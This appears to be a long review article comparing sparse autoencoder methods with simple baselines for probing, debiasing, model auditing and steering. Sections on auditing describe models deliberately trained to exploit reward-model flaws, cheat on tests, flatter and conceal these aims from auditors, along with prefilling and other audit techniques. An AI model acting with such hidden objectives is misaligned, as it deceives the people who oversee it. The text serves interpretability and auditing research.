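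The rule for choosing methods could have hurt SAEs. Adding several SAE probes to the set of candidate methods makes it more likely that one will do well on the validation data by luck. With very few training examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke those ties in favour of SAEs. But when they compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline without this rule, SAEs still did worse on average.

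The phrase "living room" shows one way SAE probes failed. A single latent detected it with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. The latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. They also had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to this task. The model ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, yet that latent had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.65.

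This seems to contradict Anthropic's result on translated prompts, where latents had done better than raw activations. The two tests used different models and SAEs, and Anthropic had added biology text to its SAE's training data. Anthropic reported results on only one translated dataset and gave no margin of error. Its result could hold for that classifier but not for SAEs in general.

### The attention-pooled probe

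The main experiments used only the last token, while Anthropic's latents had done best with max-pooling. To see whether this explained the difference, Kantamneni and colleagues also max-pooled latents over all tokens and compared them with the last-token baselines. SAE probes then outperformed the baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%.

This looked promising for SAEs, but the comparison was now lopsided, because the SAE probe could use the whole text and the ordinary probe only its last token. The researchers needed a probe that could read every token without treating single entries as meaningful, so they trained one with a simple form of attention:

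$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot x_u}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and training learns the vectors $q$ and $v$. The vector $v$ gives each token a score, as the weights of an ordinary probe do. The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts towards the total. If $q$ is zero, every token counts equally and the probe averages the scores.

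In the toy example, let both $q$ and $v$ be (1, −1). For the text with the concept, the tokens' scores are 2 and −2 and their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, so the total is about 1.93. For the text without the concept, both scores and the total are zero. The probe can therefore separate the two texts, which max-pooling had made identical.

Once a practitioner could also choose the attention-pooled probe, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won fell to 8.7%.

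These percentages rest on small numbers. The paper's text gives the number of datasets in this experiment as 60, but its table of results lists 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46. The better probe therefore removed five of nine wins, and four remained. The scores on individual datasets show a mixed picture:

| Task | Last-token probe | Best pooled SAE probe | Attention-pooled probe |
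|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Sad tweets | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
| Medical texts on digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Paraphrases | 0.891 | 0.796 | 0.867 |

The middle column shows the highest test score among several pooled SAE probes, which slightly overstates their performance. The attention-pooled probe beat the last-token probe on 18 of the 46 datasets and did equally well or slightly worse on most of the others. This is a good reason to choose between them using validation data.

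The better probe would have taken Anthropic's team little extra work. It has only two vectors to learn, or about 7,000 numbers for Gemma 2 9B, and the team already had activations for every token because it had max-pooled them. The team had also thought of attention-based pooling, which the last paragraph of its note suggests could improve the classifiers for both latents and raw activations.

### Wrong labels and full stops

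Kantamneni and colleagues also tested latents for finding flaws in a dataset, the use Anthropic had found most promising. They found two good examples with SAEs, then found that an ordinary probe could expose both flaws.

The first example was CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists use to test judgements of grammar. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences. It also fired on some sentences labelled grammatical, and the researchers found that many of these were plainly ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." An ordinary logistic regression trained on the same labels also flagged that sentence and others like it.

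To estimate how many labels were wrong, the researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote. The vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Human linguists had disagreed with only 13% in an earlier check, so the language models may have been too strict.

SAEs kept an advantage in one part of this experiment. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single latent agreed with the majority vote more often than a probe with 128 latents did, and both did considerably better than logistic regression. This is plausibly because a single latent has little freedom to fit wrong labels. But all three classifiers had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences. It may be useful for finding suspicious labels, but it was no better than the other classifiers at judging grammar.

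The second example was a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. The latent's automatic description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", would have been little help, and the researchers understood the latent by looking at where it fired.

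Neel Nanda, the paper's senior author, suggested checking whether an ordinary probe could reveal the same thing. The researchers ran their logistic regression over more than 2.5 million tokens of general text and found that most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that these flaws were still considerably quicker to find with SAE latents, because the website Neuronpedia already shows the text on which each Gemma Scope latent fires. The researchers also doubt that the method would work with an ordinary probe on every dataset. A probe has one direction, so its highest-scoring tokens mostly reveal the strongest cue, whereas a list of latents may also show the second or third. They suggest a benchmark in which people investigate many datasets in a short time, and think SAEs might win it. This is a reasonable case that SAEs save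 researchers time, but not that they find something a probe cannot.

### How early wins misled the researchers

Kantamneni and colleagues had themselves believed in SAE probes for a while. Their first look at the question had found advantages when data were scarce or labels were wrong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes three occasions on which a result in favour of SAEs faded:

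- SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when the researchers took the highest test scores. When they had to choose a method on validation data, they could not reliably tell which one would be better, so they concluded that the wins were probably chance.
- They thought that only SAEs could find the spurious cues in datasets, until they tried Nanda's check.
- Max-pooled latents looked very good until they built the attention-pooled probe.

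The researchers wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes their negative result more credible. That hope also helps explain why such mistakes are common, even when everyone acts in good faith. People who develop a new method look for a bug or a better setting when it loses, but when it wins, they have a result to publish and less reason to keep working on the baseline. The new method may go through dozens of versions while the baseline stays unchanged.

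Anthropic's note shows how hard the imbalance can be to see from inside a project. The team found that three choices made a large difference to its latent-based classifiers. It marked the user's and the assistant's turns consistently in all the data, including the data for raw activations. It trained the SAE on extra biology text, which could help only the SAE. It also applied max-pooling to both methods, but it had arrived at that choice while trying to improve the latents, so the choice may have favored them. It would be fairer to let each method use the pooling that suits it best, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

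They draw the same lesson in their paper, writing that "equivalent effort should be put into optimizing baselines", but concede that more work on SAE probes might still produce a version that beats the baselines.

Their own study also had a slight leak of test data, by their own description. They used test scores from the ordinary datasets to decide which SAEs and how many latents to use in the later experiments. If this had any effect, it should have helped the SAEs.

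### Was the test fair to sparse autoencoders?

The choice of layer may have favoured ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there. A commenter on their post noted that a model might represent a concept with a few clear features at some other layer. An SAE probe limited to a few latents would do much worse at the wrong layer, while an ordinary probe could still combine many weak clues. The commenter suggested adding probes from several layers to the quiver. The person who replied agreed that this was a fair point but doubted it would make a big difference. The experiment would be easy to run, since Gemma Scope covers every layer of the model.

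Another commenter argued that even an ideal SAE, one that finds every feature a model uses and has perfect reconstruction, might lose to ordinary probes, because a dataset's label may not match any single concept in the model. For instance, whether a headline made the front page depends on the newspaper's editors as much as on the words. Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree, writing that even the "true" features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They would like to see tests on models trained on board games, where researchers know what the features should be.

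The experiments tested whether SAEs make better detectors, and this objection does little to defend the claim that they do. If even ideal latents would not help with detection, people who want to detect something should train a probe.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) offer a more technical defence in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They argue that the out-of-distribution failures come from badly learned dictionaries and don't count against sparse coding in general. An SAE's encoder estimates all the latents in one step. The older method searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation, which is slower but doesn't depend on which concepts occurred together in the training data.

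Their theoretical argument also suggests a limit for linear probes. If a model has a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method can in principle recover them from about 920 dimensions, but a linear one needs about 20,000. Activations in a typical language model have around 4,000 dimensions.

On artificial data with known directions, the slow search recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, even in combinations that had never occurred in training. With an SAE's dictionary it did not, because the SAE had learned the wrong directions, so replacing the encoder is not enough. On Pythia-70M, a slow search with a dictionary learned by an older method was the only unsupervised method to do better than a probe on the raw activations. On Gemma 2 2B, it did better than TopK SAEs on all eight datasets.

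This work gives researchers a reason to keep looking for better dictionaries, but it hasn't yet produced a better detector for large models, because the older method also failed to learn good dictionaries when there were many concepts.

### Studies in which latents won

Other researchers have reported clear wins for classifiers built on latents. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) pooled latents over all tokens and tried converting each one to a yes or no, depending on whether it passed a threshold. Their classifier used the whole dictionary instead of a selection of latents, and it outperformed their baselines on safety-related datasets.

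One baseline was TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight. The other was a probe on the last token's activation, which, unlike the SAE classifier, could not use the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that this difference alone can produce many apparent wins for SAEs. They also tried the yes-or-no version of the latents on their own data, and it made the results worse.

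In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against concluding that pooling explains the whole disagreement. Both studies examined pooled latents, but they differed in their datasets, baselines and feature selection methods, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The survey also discusses work by Le Bail and colleagues, who adapt the sparse representation to the classification task. That may produce a good classifier that people can read, but it doesn't test whether an SAE trained without labels is useful.

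The survey's caution is sound as an explanation of why the studies differ, but a reader doesn't need a full explanation to judge whether they show that latents are better than a good probe. Gallifant and colleagues did not compare their method with a probe that could read the whole text, so their result does not settle that question.

A commercial example is harder to dismiss. In October 2025, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* described a system that detects personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to AI agents run by the Japanese company Rakuten. The developers could not train on real customers' data, so they used synthetic examples. SAE probes generalized from these to real data much better than other probes did. Anthropic's team had hoped latents would help with this kind of shift, and the task mattered to a paying customer.

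Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result. But according to the notes to an interview with the technology podcast Latent Space, its staff also discussed why latents sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations, with hallucination, harmful intent and personal information as examples. The latents' advantage may depend on details of the data or the SAE, even within one type of task.

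Lamsiyah and colleagues want to settle such disagreements by giving both kinds of classifier the same labels and tuning budget. Some recent work already includes more of the necessary checks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares classifiers on 20 selected latents with a probe on the full activation and with classifiers on 20 latents chosen at random.

That study also guards against a subtle form of the selection problem. Researchers often tune a classifier by cross-validation, which means splitting the training data into parts and testing on each part in turn. If they pick the best latents before splitting the data, the test examples have already influenced the choice, and the score comes out too high. The risk is greatest for SAEs because they have tens of thousands of latents. The researchers therefore selected latents again for every split, using only that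 split's training examples.

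## Tasks without labels: bias removal and the auditing game

The comparisons of classifiers all used labelled data, so they left out the cases where SAEs should help most. Sometimes researchers cannot train a probe because nobody can collect examples that separate the thing of interest from everything else. Sam Marks led two projects, in 2024 and 2025, that tried SAEs on tasks of this kind. The SAEs worked both times, but much simpler methods also worked.

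### SHIFT and the profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using Pythia-70M's activations averaged over all the tokens of a biography. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can get every answer right by detecting gender, and testing it on more data of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

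The classifier mostly learned gender. On a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The published figures imply that it was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the time on female professors and male nurses.

The usual remedies need labelled data in which gender and profession come apart, such as biographies of some male nurses. Marks and colleagues assumed that there were none. Their method, SHIFT (short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

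1. **Find the latents that matter to the classifier.** The effect of latent $i$ is the change in the classifier's loss $m$ when the latent is set to zero, $m(x \mid h_i = 0) - m(x)$. Rerunning the model for every latent would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. This left 67 latents, from SAEs at many points in the model.
2. **Have a person judge each one.** The researchers looked at the text on which a latent fires and the words it makes more likely. One latent fired on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née", so they marked it as irrelevant to the job. They kept another that fired on "nurse" and "RN". They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
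3. **Switch off the irrelevant latents** by holding them at zero.
4. **Retrain the classifier (optional)** on the same biased data, now that most of the information about gender is gone.

The table shows the results on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

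| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on the labels it had to do without. The researchers did compare it with other methods. One was a concept bottleneck classifier, which sees only how similar a biography's activations are to those of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". They also tried using neurons instead of latents, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to switch off, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

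All of these alternatives work on the model's activations. None of them changes the text.

### Deleting the gendered words

About a year later, a LessWrong post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, tried that by deleting pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a linear probe on the same biased selection of people. On balanced data the probe was 93.7% accurate, and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

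The comparison slightly favors word deletion, because this probe read layer 1 of Pythia-70M. At layer 4, where Marks and colleagues put their classifier, deletion gave 86.5%, somewhat less than SHIFT achieved even without retraining. Someone with only the biased data would have trouble telling which layer is better, since a classifier that detects gender looks excellent on those data. But the task clearly requires very little computation from a language model. For a different model, the author trained a probe on the embeddings alone, before the model had computed anything, and got 92.7% after deleting the words.

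SHIFT also relied heavily on single words. Ten of the 55 latents belonged to the SAE on the embeddings, where a latent can respond only to the identity of a token. Switching off just those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, while switching off the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The later latents did contribute, but some of them may also do little more than detect "she". *Sparse Feature Circuits* notes in an appendix that many of the latents simply detect gendered pronouns or names.

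In a comment on the post, Marks agreed that a simple method with the same information can match SHIFT on this task. He distinguished between showing that a method works as intended and showing that it is better than the alternatives. The task still shows that SHIFT works as intended, because switching off latents might have left enough information about gender for retraining to pick it up again, and that didn't happen. But it no longer shows that SHIFT is better than the alternatives. Marks also worried that if SHIFT worked here because it amounts to deleting words, it may fail wherever deleting words fails. He thought only further experiments could settle this.

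Marks stood by the argument in principle. He wrote elsewhere that the task was easier than he had expected, but that interpretability has a chance at some problems where almost nothing else does. One of his examples is a model that may have learned to tell people either what it believes or what they believe. If labelers can't spot their own mistakes, both kinds of model get the same scores, and more labels from the same people won't help. A person who can read the model's latents might still see the difference. Marks expects most of interpretability's value to come from such cases, and only about 35% from discovering problems that nobody anticipated.

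Another commenter doubted that these cases arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. The doubt is justified for gender, because a language model could easily write pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they describe a man or a woman, and a researcher could use them to find and remove a gender direction. The rules of the experiment excluded this, but a practitioner would have no reason to avoid it. Marks's example of the two kinds of model is much harder. Researchers could use questions that they can answer and most people get wrong, but they would have to hope that the result carries over to questions that nobody can answer.

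By the time of the post, other researchers had adopted the task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), a paper on SAEs for rare concepts, used the same kind of classifier to compare general and specialised SAEs, and SAEBench includes a similar test. An SAE may score well on such a test mostly because it has latents for words like "she".

### A model with a hidden objective

People auditing a model don't know what they are looking for, whereas a person using SHIFT only has to recognise an unwanted feature. In March 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, reported on a game designed for practising such audits.

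Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores answers in place of human judges. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. It began to exploit the other five too, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

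Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The times in the table show how long a team took to discover that the model knew about the invented flaws. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue it.

| Team | Access | What worked | Hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | SAE latents | 1.5 | 1.5 |
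| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | SAE latents and prefilling | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, no SAEs | Prefilling, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Nothing | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1 was a single researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the latents active at the end of it. After almost 200, the researcher found one that fired most strongly on some of the invented documents in the training data.

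The fastest win therefore used SAEs, but the times are weaker evidence for SAEs than they seem. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team. One researcher in New York solved the game before most of the others, in California, were awake, so the organisers split the team in two. Team 1's time is therefore the best result from a larger group. The rest of that group, Team 2, also had SAEs but took longer than Team 3, which had none.

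Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than access to activations. Team 3 was allowed to inspect the model's internals but only prompted it, much as Team 4 did. The main difference was that Team 3 could search the training data.

### Semantic search over the training data

The three successful teams all won by finding the invented documents, which made up only 0.01% of the training text they received. The researchers therefore checked afterwards whether ordinary semantic search would have found them. This method uses a small language model to turn the query and each document into vectors, then ranks the documents by how close they are to the query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th, so an auditor could have found it by reading the top 20 results.

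This changed the researchers' view of Team 1's latent, which they had first taken as a way to uncover knowledge that the model was hiding. Semantic search doesn't use the model under investigation, so it can't reveal what that model knows. The latent may likewise have fired because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving oddly. Team 1's result was also no longer a practical example of SAEs making a task possible, since a simpler method would have worked.

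SAEs did better with other inputs. Semantic search usually failed when the query was an example of the odd behaviour instead of a description of it. On one such example, an answer about wedding rings that needlessly gave the atomic number of gold, an SAE latent for reward-model flaws ranked 18th out of a million. Only 83 latents were active more than 90% of the time on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in ordinary conversations, and two of them were about reward-model flaws.

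This is the paper's best evidence that SAEs can reveal something a text search cannot. A list of 83 latents is short enough for an auditor to read. But by then the researchers knew the answer, and they were using better SAEs than the teams had during the game. They also thought of this auditing technique only after noticing that such a latent was often active on the marker. Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability can help with audits in principle, but that showing it helps in practice would take more blind experiments.

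### Later audits, with and without activations

Later studies replaced the human teams with AI auditors, which can repeat an investigation many times. In October 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*) trained models to keep a secret, such as the user's gender or an encoded instruction, and had small language models act as auditors and guess the secret from various clues. When the auditors asked about the secret directly, they succeeded more than 90% of the time on these two kinds of secret by using prefilling or a related trick in which the model writes the user's next message. Clues from SAEs and other tools that read activations also helped, but less.

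An earlier draft of that study reported more favourable results for the interpretability tools. The researchers had trained some of the models almost entirely on conversations related to the secret, which left traces of it throughout the activations and, for one kind of secret, made the tools unrealistically effective. In the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. An artificial test can favour SAEs even when researchers compare them with a proper baseline.

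The largest comparison so far is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which covers 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

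| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and text completion without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Conversation and writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation and prefilling | 51.6% |

For the techniques in the last three rows, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without these prompts, the three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation, so the effort put into the tools accounts for much of the gain. The researchers also refined the SAE tool by filtering out tokens where the active latents had no common theme, but it provided little benefit on any type of model.

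SAEs did help in one case, a model with a hidden dislike of AI regulation. Without them, the agent detected the dislike in only 1 of 16 runs. With them, it succeeded in 8, after latents about regulation and government led it to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs with text completion, 15 with prefilling, and 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words.

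Part of the problem was the agent. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE tool produced a latent about the format of competition problems, but the agent responded with general questions about coding. A more capable agent might have followed the clue. The SAEs also came from Goodfire, which had trained them for ordinary Llama, whereas the teams in the auditing game used SAEs trained on the altered model's own data. *AuditBench* therefore tests off-the-shelf SAEs better than it tests the best SAEs an auditor could build.

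Its results on the hardest models bear on the common hope that interpretability will take over once models conceal information too well for prompting to work. On the models that revealed the least, the advantage of prompting tools largely disappeared. But the tools that read or edit activations did worse on average than conversation alone, and no tool of any kind beat conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

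Another task without labels is finding unexpected differences between two models, such as a model before and after an update. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) made the first systematic comparison between an SAE method and one in which a language model describes the differences. An improved version of the simpler method did about as well and usually found more abstract differences in behaviour.

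### What a good baseline counts against

During an exchange about Google DeepMind's negative results, Marks argued that if a baseline unrelated to interpretability succeeds, tasks that need interpretability are rarer than people thought, which lowers the value of the whole field. The result counts only against SAEs if the successful baseline is another interpretability method.

Marks puts semantic search almost entirely in the first category. His example of the second is the finding that ordinary linear probes can also expose flaws in a dataset, as Kantamneni and colleagues showed with punctuation in AI-written text. The researchers used that probe to understand the dataset. Marks does not count a probe as interpretability if it only sorts texts and nobody examines its direction. On this view, many of the cases where SAE classifiers lost should lower people's opinion of interpretability in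 general.

The same distinction applies to the audits. Activation oracles did better than SAEs at exposing the dislike of AI regulation, which counts against SAEs only. Prompting tools did better than both overall, which counts against reading activations at all, at least for now. But a simple baseline can also win because the task was too easy, as with the biographies, and such a win is little evidence about harder tasks. Marks relies on this when he defends SHIFT in principle. His defence is reasonable, but SHIFT will lack a demonstration until someone finds a task on which it succeeds and deleting words fails.

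### Why these baselines were hard to think of

When a task has no labels, researchers have no standard baseline like the probe, so they have to invent one for that task. Marks and colleagues wanted a general method for removing unwanted signals, so they compared SHIFT with other general methods that work under the same restrictions. Deleting words works only when a few known words carry the signal, so it isn't a general method. Researchers would think of it by looking for a quick way to solve this particular dataset.

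The researchers already had most of what they needed to test deleting gendered words. They had written a list of 20 words about nursing and universities for the concept bottleneck, and a list of gendered words would have been about as short. They had also learned which words to delete by inspecting the latents. The test would then have taken a find-and-replace and one new linear classifier.

In the auditing game, interpreting a latent as revealing what the model was hiding made it harder to see that a search engine with no access to the model could compete. The comparison made sense only once somebody noticed that the auditor understood the latent by reading the training documents on which it fired. The researchers noticed this and published the comparison together with the game. The word-deletion result took longer to come out. Its author had it in December but published it on LessWrong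 months later, with an apology for the untidy notebooks.

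## The AxBench comparison and the review norms before it

The obvious way to make a model bring up baseball is to ask it to, which gives steering a simple baseline that auditing for hidden objectives lacks. Yet at the end of 2024 researchers had no benchmark that compared SAEs with prompts and other steering methods on the same concepts. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, released one, AxBench, on 28 January 2025. Prompting steered models far better than SAEs did. At detecting concepts, SAEs did badly when the researchers relied on the latents' published labels, and fairly well when they chose the latents themselves.

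### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench has 500 concepts, all drawn from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each is supposed to be represented by some latent. Methods that need labels got 144 synthetic examples per concept. The tests used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each.

In the steering test, the model receives an ordinary request that has nothing to do with the concept, and the method has to make it work the concept into its answer. A language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it includes the concept ($c$), whether it does what the request asked ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

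$$s = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scoring, steered Gemma 2 9B with a latent for alcohol and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this 2 for the concept, 2 for following the request and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. With a latent for China, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency, but 0 for following the request, so it scored 0 overall.

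The harmonic mean is 0 if any of the three scores is 0, and otherwise at least 1, because the lowest scores left are three 1s. A method with an average of 0.2 must therefore have scored 0 on at least 80% of its answers.

### The steering results

The table gives each method's average over the two models and four layers. The last column is a lower limit derived from the argument above, so the true share of zeros is probably higher.

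| Method | Average steering score | Answers scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | At least 10% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | At least 38% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | At least 76% |
| SAE | 0.165 | At least 83% |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | At least 90% |

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for Gemma to include the concept in its answers. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute. It trains small extra matrices and adds them to the model's weights, which doesn't require anyone to interpret an activation.

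The average score for prompting also rose with model size, from about 0.71 on Gemma 2 2B to 1.07 on Gemma 2 9B, while the average for SAE steering stayed at about 0.16. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result makes sense, because larger models follow instructions better and nothing similar makes a latent's direction better at steering.

The paper's title says that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". For steering, prompting did so by a wide margin. Difference-in-means also beat SAEs, but it failed on at least three quarters of the answers, so neither it nor SAEs would be much use for controlling a model this way. The linear probe, the baseline missing from most of the earlier papers, did worse than the SAE.

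Wu and colleagues also tested their own method, ReFT-r1, which uses the labelled examples to learn one direction for both steering and detection. It averaged 0.543, the best score among methods that steer along a single direction. The researchers therefore had something to gain from a poor result for SAEs. But they reported that prompting beat their own method too, by a wide margin, and they chose concepts from the SAEs' own labels, which should have helped the SAEs.

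Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That matters if the purpose is to find out how well researchers understand activations, but much less to someone choosing a way to control a model, who can use its existing ability to follow instructions. A better defence of steering is that prompts have weaknesses of their own, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks. The basic AxBench task has a cooperative user and a harmless topic, so it provides little evidence about whether steering would hold up where an instruction fails.

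### Why a good detector can be a bad steering direction

The probe's last place on steering is surprising because it was one of the two best methods on detection. It probably steers poorly because training gives a probe whatever weights best separate the examples, and those weights need not point in the direction of the concept.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The concept is present at strength $c$ and some unrelated property at strength $n$, and

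$$x = c\,(1, 0) + n\,(1, 1)$$

The first entry mixes the two and the second contains only the unrelated property. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first leaves exactly $c$. But adding $\alpha(1, -1)$ to the activation does something else:

$$\alpha\,(1, -1) = 2\alpha\,(1, 0) - \alpha\,(1, 1)$$

This adds the concept but also pushes the unrelated property strongly in the negative direction. A real activation contains many such properties, and steering with a probe may disturb many of them at once.

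Difference-in-means avoids this problem if the unrelated property is equally common in the positive and negative examples. The $n$ terms then cancel and the result points along (1, 0). SAE steering also avoids it, in principle, because it uses the decoder. The encoder reads a latent's value, as the probe does, while the decoder learns what to add to an activation when the concept is present. Jørgensen and Hansen make this distinction, citing 2014 work on brain imaging by Haufe and colleagues.

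This complicates the case for the missing baseline. If the teams of 2023 and 2024 had tried only a probe, it would have been a strong competitor to SAEs for detection but a very weak one for steering. Someone who used the probe only for steering would have gotten a result that made SAEs look good.

### How much of the detection gap comes from labels

For detection, AxBench measures how well each method separates text that contains a concept from text that doesn't.

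| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 |

The last row shows how well the SAE works when a user looks up a concept, picks the latent whose automatic description matches, and uses its activity to detect the concept. The latent ranks a random positive example below a random negative one about 30% of the time.

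For the third row, Wu and colleagues used the same SAEs but searched all the latents for the one that best separated the training examples. This closed about nine tenths of the gap to difference-in-means. So the SAEs usually contained a latent that detected the concept fairly well, but the published labels often pointed to a different one.

That is partly good news for SAEs, since better labels may be easier to produce than better dictionaries. But the search needs labelled examples, and computing a difference-in-means vector from those examples is faster and gives a slightly better detector. Part of the improvement may also come from the search itself, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that random directions did nearly as well on a similar test.

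The bag-of-words classifier uses only the words in a text and never runs Gemma, yet it scored 0.914, about the same as the best SAE latent. Most of the concepts must therefore be easy to recognise from vocabulary, probably because a language model wrote the examples, and a model asked for text about a concept tends to use the obvious words. So the detection half of AxBench is a poor test of whether a method can read something from activations that isn't plain from the text. It does give good evidence about the labels, because a latent that scores more than 0.2 below a word count has the wrong label or very large gaps in what it detects.

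Choosing the latents that detected best did not improve steering. Their average steering score was 0.157, slightly lower than the 0.165 for the latents with matching labels. Bad labels therefore could not explain why SAEs steered so badly in this experiment.

### The rebuttal of 2026

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen, of the Technical University of Denmark, challenged that conclusion. In their paper's title, which reverses AxBench's, they say that SAEs actually *can* outperform simple baselines. They call the paper a partial rebuttal, and their argument is about how latents are labelled. They matched latents to the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, instead of asking a language model to describe each latent. The posts came from eleven of the site's question-and-answer forums, including ones on cooking, law and sports.

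Their procedure, for each forum, is as follows:

1. Run the posts through Gemma 2 9B and record the share of tokens in each post on which each latent fires.
2. Treat a latent as detecting a tag when that share is above some threshold, and pick the threshold that works best.
3. Score every pair of latent and tag by how well the two agree.
4. Drop tags that occur fewer than 50 times, and latents that do poorly on an existing measure of how suitable a latent is for steering.
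5. Keep the 50 best pairs.

The score in step 3 is a version of F1, a common measure that combines how many of the tagged posts a latent catches with how many untagged posts it fires on by mistake. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted it so that common and rare tags are comparable. In terms of rates, their formula amounts to

$$F = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{2\,\text{TPR} + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\text{FPR} + (1 - \text{TPR})}$$

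where TPR is the share of tagged posts that the latent detects and FPR is the share of untagged posts on which it gives a false alarm. They set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which multiplies false alarms by 999. A latent that detects 90% of the baseball posts and 1% of the others scores only 0.15. One that detects 60% of the baseball posts and 0.1% of the others scores 0.46. The procedure therefore favours latents that fire on almost nothing except the topic, even if they miss many of the posts about it.

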